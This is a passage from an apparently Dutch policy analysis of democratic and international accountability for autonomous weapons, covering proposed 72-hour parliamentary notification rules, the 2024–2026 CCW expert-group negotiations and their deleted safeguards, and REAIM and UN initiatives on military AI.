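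Delayed release works only if the release date is set in advance. The House learned about Hawija after more than four years because journalists persisted, and the ministry had not planned to publish the facts then. A rule could require the ministry to publish the place, date and known casualties of every strike within, for example, 30 days, unless the minister explains to the defence committee in confidence why a strike needs longer. Such a rule would do little harm to a unit that has moved on, but the settings of a munition that remains in service for twenty years may need to stay secret for most of that time.

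An army also takes a risk when it keeps a weapon's weakness secret. If the classifier confuses trucks with launchers, the enemy may find out by testing captured munitions, while the members of parliament who vote on the next purchase still do not know.

### A notice within 72 hours

All these channels leave the government much freedom over when it informs parliament. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose a 72-hour deadline for notifying a parliamentary oversight body when a government authorises an autonomous system for an offensive operation. The deadline would apply if the system can act without a person approving each engagement and could affect civilian infrastructure. They designed the rule for cyber operations, such as malware that spreads by itself, but a similar one could apply to munitions.

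In the notice, the government would confirm that it has established internally which unit deployed the system and which commander is responsible, and that somebody assessed proportionality. It would also state the scope of the targets and the collateral effects it foresees. The underlying intelligence would stay secret. After its review, the oversight body would publish a finding, with secret passages removed.

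A ministry could easily fill in a form, so the oversight body could also question the people who carried out the internal review, in a closed session. Malik and colleagues argue that several people will find it hard to keep a false story consistent under questioning. They admit that nobody has tested this for secret operations, and that research on the American Congress gives a reason for doubt. Legislators tend to prefer to wait for complaints rather than search for problems themselves, because searching takes time and wins few votes. A dated notice at least gives them something specific to look into.

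The deadline has a precedent in American law, which requires the defence secretary to notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as an attempt to kill or capture a particular person. For offensive cyber operations by the armed forces, the law requires only a quarterly briefing, in which one autonomous attack can go unnoticed among many other activities.

Malik and colleagues compared the laws on six oversight bodies to see which could receive a notice. Their main finding is that, in most cases, the law that gives a body the best access to secret material also keeps it away from operations in progress. They had expected the bodies with this access to be the most suitable recipients.

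| Country | Main obstacle to receiving a notice |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The committee may examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over |
| Australia | The law excludes all particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany | The body oversees the intelligence services, not the army's cyber forces |
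| India | The committee has no legal right to secret briefings |
| United States | The intelligence committees could receive a notice about a covert action, but not automatically about a military operation |

They conclude that at most one of the six could lawfully receive such a notice today. They point to Canada as a model for reform. A minister there can postpone the review of a current operation if the review would do harm, but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends.

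The authors coded the laws themselves, then checked their coding by having a language model code the same bodies in three separate runs. In each run, as in the authors' coding, exactly one body could receive a notice. The model's scores matched the authors' exactly in only 53% of cases, though they were within one step in 94%. Runs of the same model may also share misreadings, so a lawyer from each country would be a better check.

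Their historical evidence is weaker. They find that no legislature reviewed any of three cyber operations beforehand: the Stuxnet attack on Iran, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon. But Russia carried out NotPetya and China carried out Volt Typhoon, and a notification law would have changed little in either case. For Stuxnet, which they attribute to the United States and Israel, they rely on journalists' reporting, which might have missed a secret briefing.

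### Would it work in The Hague?

Malik and colleagues did not study the Netherlands, where Article 68 contains no ban on information about current operations. The House is therefore in a better position than the British or Australian committee, but a minister can invoke the vague exception for "the interest of the State" at any time. The House can question witnesses under oath only in a formal parliamentary inquiry, which it rarely holds. The committee that receives the secret intelligence plan deals with the intelligence services, so the law would have to name another recipient for notices about munitions, most likely the defence committee or a small group of its members.

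The law would also have to define what counts as one deployment. If every launch required a notice, a brigade launching 20 munitions a day would send the committee 600 notices a month, and the committee would read hardly any of them. A single notice for the whole campaign would contain little about any particular location, such as one road with trucks. A workable compromise would be to require a notice when a commander first authorises a type of munition, and another whenever someone widens its limits, for instance by allowing a larger area or a shorter veto period. A monthly count of launches, vetoes and suspected civilian casualties could accompany these notices.

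The notice would still come too late to save the people in the truck, because the munition searches for half an hour and the government has three days to send it. But it would give somebody outside the ministry a dated record of the harm the commander expected. The state lost the Chora case because it could not produce such a record fifteen years later. In the Hawija case, such a notice would have made it harder to leave a wrong answer to the House uncorrected for four years.

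Malik and colleagues themselves note that if the duty begins only once the government has completed its internal review, a government can avoid it by never completing one. They therefore want authorisation itself to trigger the duty.

The exemption for purely defensive systems leaves a larger loophole. It is meant to avoid discouraging governments from using AI for protection, and it makes sense for a Goalkeeper. But a government could also call a munition defensive if it searches for launchers in Lithuania after a Russian attack, and the House would then receive neither an Article 100 letter nor a notice. A Dutch law could close this gap by exempting only weapons that fire at incoming threats and requiring a notice for any weapon that goes out to search for targets, whatever the mission's purpose.

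## International rules under negotiation

Members of the Dutch parliament can question their own minister about the truck strike, but not a minister from an allied country or Russia. Other states can question those ministers, which in Bovens's terms makes the state the actor and other states the forum. States need a common definition of the weapons concerned, duties that all of them accept, and a way to find out whether the others comply. International talks have produced a definition and a list of non-binding duties, but almost nothing on how to check compliance.

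The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

### From guiding principles to a draft

The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and founded their expert group, the GGE LAWS, in 2016. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles. One, quoted in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), is that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained". Another requires states to ensure accountability by operating such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. A state could endorse all eleven without changing anything, because the principles do not specify who in that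 chain must know or decide what.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group met three times in 2021 and could not agree on any conclusions. According to the group's 2023 report, states must ensure that these weapons comply with international law throughout their life cycle. Where necessary, states should also limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and train the operators. These limits closely resemble the Dutch advisers' criteria for human control.

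Later that year the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. The Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. Its ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" at the second session of 2024, and delegations revised it until the final session. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years, and In den Bosch also convened many informal consultations.

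The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", a rule that explains much of the negotiation's outcome. It makes concessions easier, since a state can withdraw them if it dislikes the final package. It also lets a delegation use the last week to reopen a paragraph that nobody had questioned for years.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen called it "an important step" in a message quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is not binding, but diplomats and arms control experts consider it the most substantial progress in more than a decade, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

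### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, in a way that results in loss of life. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put the group's understanding of this paragraph on record on the last day. Under that understanding, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. It applies if the system itself chooses objects from a class of targets. The group distinguished this from a specific set of targets that the attackers have identified themselves, such as one particular formation.

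On this reading, the definition seems to cover the munition in the truck case, because "missile launchers" is a class and the munition can attack one while the operator does nothing. A government could still argue that an operator who watches the screen and decides not to veto has intervened, and paragraph 25 does not clearly rule this out. The Dutch advisory bodies' strict definition does not cover the munition.

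Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, but the final text covers those "operating together". In den Bosch said the two phrases meant the same thing. The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts this on EJIL: Talk!, because in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that work together can change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not a weapon might then need a legal review because it could feed data to one. If a Dutch drone passed the truck as a target to an ally's munition, the two machines could count as a single weapon system with two owners, even if neither country's lawyers had reviewed them together.

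### What states agreed to do

In den Bosch presented the report to the treaty's parties a week later. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, contains his summary of the elements. Besides the definition, they comprise:

- the application of humanitarian law to these weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations;
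- a requirement of control and human judgement, to ensure that attacks comply with the law;
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that its use and expected effects can be understood;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

On responsibility, the group built on what states had accepted in 2019. Its March 2026 draft repeated that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to a machine and referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty. That month, In den Bosch told Reuters, in an article on ThePrint, that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps because humanitarian law binds states and individuals, not machines. A non-binding text can restate those duties, but it cannot create the strict liability that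 AIV and CAVV proposed in 2021.

States disagreed about the word order of the control requirement. The June 2026 draft required "human judgement and control", but the final report requires "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a state could argue that software may exercise control. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the June wording. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, describes the disagreement as one of the sharpest of the session.

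Pakistan had explained in 2025 why both judgement and control matter. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on that decision, for instance by stopping the attack or changing its target. The operator in the truck case could stop the munition but had little information on which to base a judgement. Software that keeps a munition inside its area is useful, and the Dutch government accepts it as part of a wider process, but the new wording risks letting a state present such software as a replacement for the person who can stop an attack.

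Paragraph 37, on legal review, is one of several in which the group used the word "must". Hours before the report was adopted, Turkey declared that these paragraphs only reflect duties a state already has. Each state would therefore review its weapons according to its own obligations, and Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Turkey added that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant human control, and that nothing in the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data.

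The Netherlands must already review its weapons under Article 36, so paragraph 37 changes little for Dutch munitions. It would have been more valuable if it had bound Turkey, a NATO ally that exports armed drones. Turkey's declaration was unusually frank, but it shows how a state can join a consensus without accepting any new obligation.

The group's conclusions have included training since 2023. A proper investigation needs records as well as trained people, but states removed the clause on records in the final week.

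### What the group deleted

Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the chair's draft of 5 June and found that several safeguards had disappeared.

| Safeguard in the June draft | What it could have meant in the truck case |
|---|---|
| States can sufficiently predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works | The ministry needs logs and test results before it allows the munition into service |
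| Nobody uses the weapon if they cannot foresee and limit its effects as the law requires | The commander needs a reliable estimate of traffic on the roads |
| States review changes that affect how the weapon finds and attacks targets | Lawyers see the test results of a retrained classifier |
| The weapon does not substantially change its targets or mission limits without a person's approval | The munition cannot extend its own search |
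| States limit the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself | One launch cannot lead to a long series of mistakes |
| States do not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully | The supplier's government has to stop the sale of a munition that fails this test |

Some wording on mission limits may have stayed in the text. In its declaration, Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand.

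The deletion of traceability matters most for accountability. On 2 September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, for example of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks. None of the four terms appears in the final report.

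The complaint about unclear terms is not very convincing. Delegations had a workable definition of traceability within a day, and NATO's members, including Turkey and the United States, had already accepted explainability and traceability as a principle in 2021. The requirement that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood" preserves part of that principle, but a commander can have a good understanding of a munition before launch and still have no record of what it did.

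The argument over foreseeable effects was closer. Israel said that the law requires attackers to assess the expected harm reasonably with the information they have, but does not require them to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already limits these weapons to lawful use. Austria answered that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires, so removing the clause does not change the duty of Dutch commanders. It does take away a plain statement of the rule that other states could have cited against states outside the protocol.

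A week later Austria told the other parties that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Supporters of a treaty nevertheless decided to work with what remained of the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report incompletely reflects the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

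### The decision of 21 November 2026

The parties had to decide at their Review Conference in November whether to start those negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements. Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (UNODA, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

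On 21 November, governments at the UN arms conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft the text, The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

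The United States thinks existing law is sufficient. It had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, so the two-year deadline is a modest defeat for it. But the previous group also worked to a fixed term without a decision on the type of instrument, and its hardest disagreements came up in the last week. The same could easily happen in the new group.

Russia agrees that humanitarian law applies in full and that human control matters, but it wants each state to choose its own form of control. In September it told the other parties that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It also insists on the CCW as the forum and calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive. China supports developing the rules further, through a mandate that everyone accepts.

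Austria speaks for many of the states that want a treaty. It argued in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing, and it wanted a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Without such a protocol, it expects each country to interpret the law in its own way. In a statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged the conference to act.

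The Netherlands supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of other autonomous weapons. In the *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), a letter to parliament, the Dutch ministers of defence and foreign affairs wrote that they considered it important for states that develop or use these weapons to take part. This gives the United States and Russia much influence over what the Netherlands can achieve.

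### Military AI in general

The expert group deals only with weapons, so software that merely proposes targets, such as NATO's Maven system, largely falls outside its work. The Netherlands treats military AI in general as a separate, complementary subject and has promoted it through the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits.

- The Hague, February 2023: around 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a short call to action.
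- Seoul, September 2024: 61 countries signed the Blueprint for Action, which covers explainability, traceability, reliability, human involvement and the management of data. China did not sign.
- A Coruña, February 2026: Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The United States and China did not.

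The falling number of signatures suggests that making a text voluntary does not guarantee broad support. The decline may reflect the change of government in Washington more than the text's content, because the 2026 declaration was hardly more demanding than the blueprint.

At the first summit, the Netherlands also launched the Global Commission on REAIM, a group of independent experts. After two years' work, it published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025, with recommendations for states, armed forces and industry. Prime Minister Dick Schoof presented the report to the UN General Assembly, and the Dutch defence ministry began studying how to carry out the recommendations for military organisations.

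The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN. Their 2024 resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The Secretary-General collected the views of states and others in a June 2025 report, as the resolution requested. A second resolution, in 2025, called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The General Assembly adopted both resolutions by large majorities. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions as a new forum for international norms on military AI.

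The United States started its own initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. Nearly 60 countries, including the Netherlands, have endorsed it. They promise to conduct legal reviews, to have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences, and to use methods and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out the declaration.

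### Who checks compliance?

| Text | Accountability | Transparency | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE elements, 2026 | Human responsibility, control and judgement | Use and effects can be understood; traceability deleted | None |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Human involvement | Explainability and traceability | None |
| *Responsible by Design*, 2025 | Compliance built in from the design stage | Advice to states, armed forces and industry | None |
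| UN resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | International law applies throughout the life cycle | States exchange views | None |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Oversight by senior officials | Auditable documentation, some public reporting | None |

The Political Declaration comes closest to creating a duty to give account, because a state that has promised to publish information can expect questions if it publishes nothing. But each state decides what is "appropriate" to publish, and nobody can demand more. The Blueprint is stronger on traceability than the later text on weapons, even though a missing record is most likely to concern a death when weapons are involved.

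Inspections like those for chemical weapons would not solve the problem of verifying limits on autonomous weapons. An inspector can count canisters of nerve agent, but a munition that waits for an operator's approval may look the same as one that attacks without it. The difference can be a single setting, which a state could change an hour after the inspector leaves. Few governments would let a rival read their source code.

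States could check each other's procedures more easily than each other's weapons. They could exchange summaries of weapon reviews and report each year how many operators they trained and how many suspected mistakes they investigated. A dishonest state could falsify this information, so the exchange would work best among allies, who have some reason to trust each other and often share the data that an attack depends on.

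### A forum with the great powers or a treaty without them

The Netherlands has good reason to prefer a forum that includes the major military powers, because a ban signed only by countries without advanced autonomous weapons would protect few people. The preference is also practical, since Dutch soldiers operate with American forces and may one day face Russian ones. Negotiation by consensus has also produced a definition that both the United States and Russia accepted, and it is broad enough to include a munition like the one in the truck case.

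Critics reply that consensus gives the states with the most to lose a veto over the rules. The September deletions support them, as does a meeting of the parties in November 2025. Supporters had submitted to that meeting a statement by 42 countries in favour of negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes the statement, which Brazil had read out that September. Reaching Critical Will reports that the parties cut the meeting from three days to one, skipped the general debate and finished after 31 minutes.

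States that want a treaty could also pursue one through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024, it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. States are much more willing to vote for talks than to sign a treaty, but the Arms Trade Treaty is one precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by a vote within days. China abstained from that vote but joined the treaty in 2020.

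Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines outside the CCW because they found the existing rules too weak. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, but in 2025 five NATO members that border Russia decided to leave, largely because Russia had never accepted the same limits. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face similar pressure sooner, because armies expect to use these weapons in the future.

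The choice depends mainly on whether the United States and Russia will ever accept a rule that changes what they do. Little in the 2026 talks suggests they will soon. If they only accept restatements of existing law, their participation gives the text more authority but does not add protection for civilians. A treaty among willing states would at least bind the Dutch ministry that buys the munition in the truck case, and it could allow joint operations with countries that have not joined, as the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions does.

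The Netherlands does not have to choose immediately, because it can take part in the new group for two years and meanwhile agree with willing allies on some of the safeguards that the previous group deleted. Traceability would be the easiest to start with, because a duty to keep records does not stop an army from attacking a lawful target, and a country that keeps them gives up no advantage if Russia refuses to do the same. If the experts produce another non-binding text by the end of 2028, waiting for consensus will be much harder to defend.
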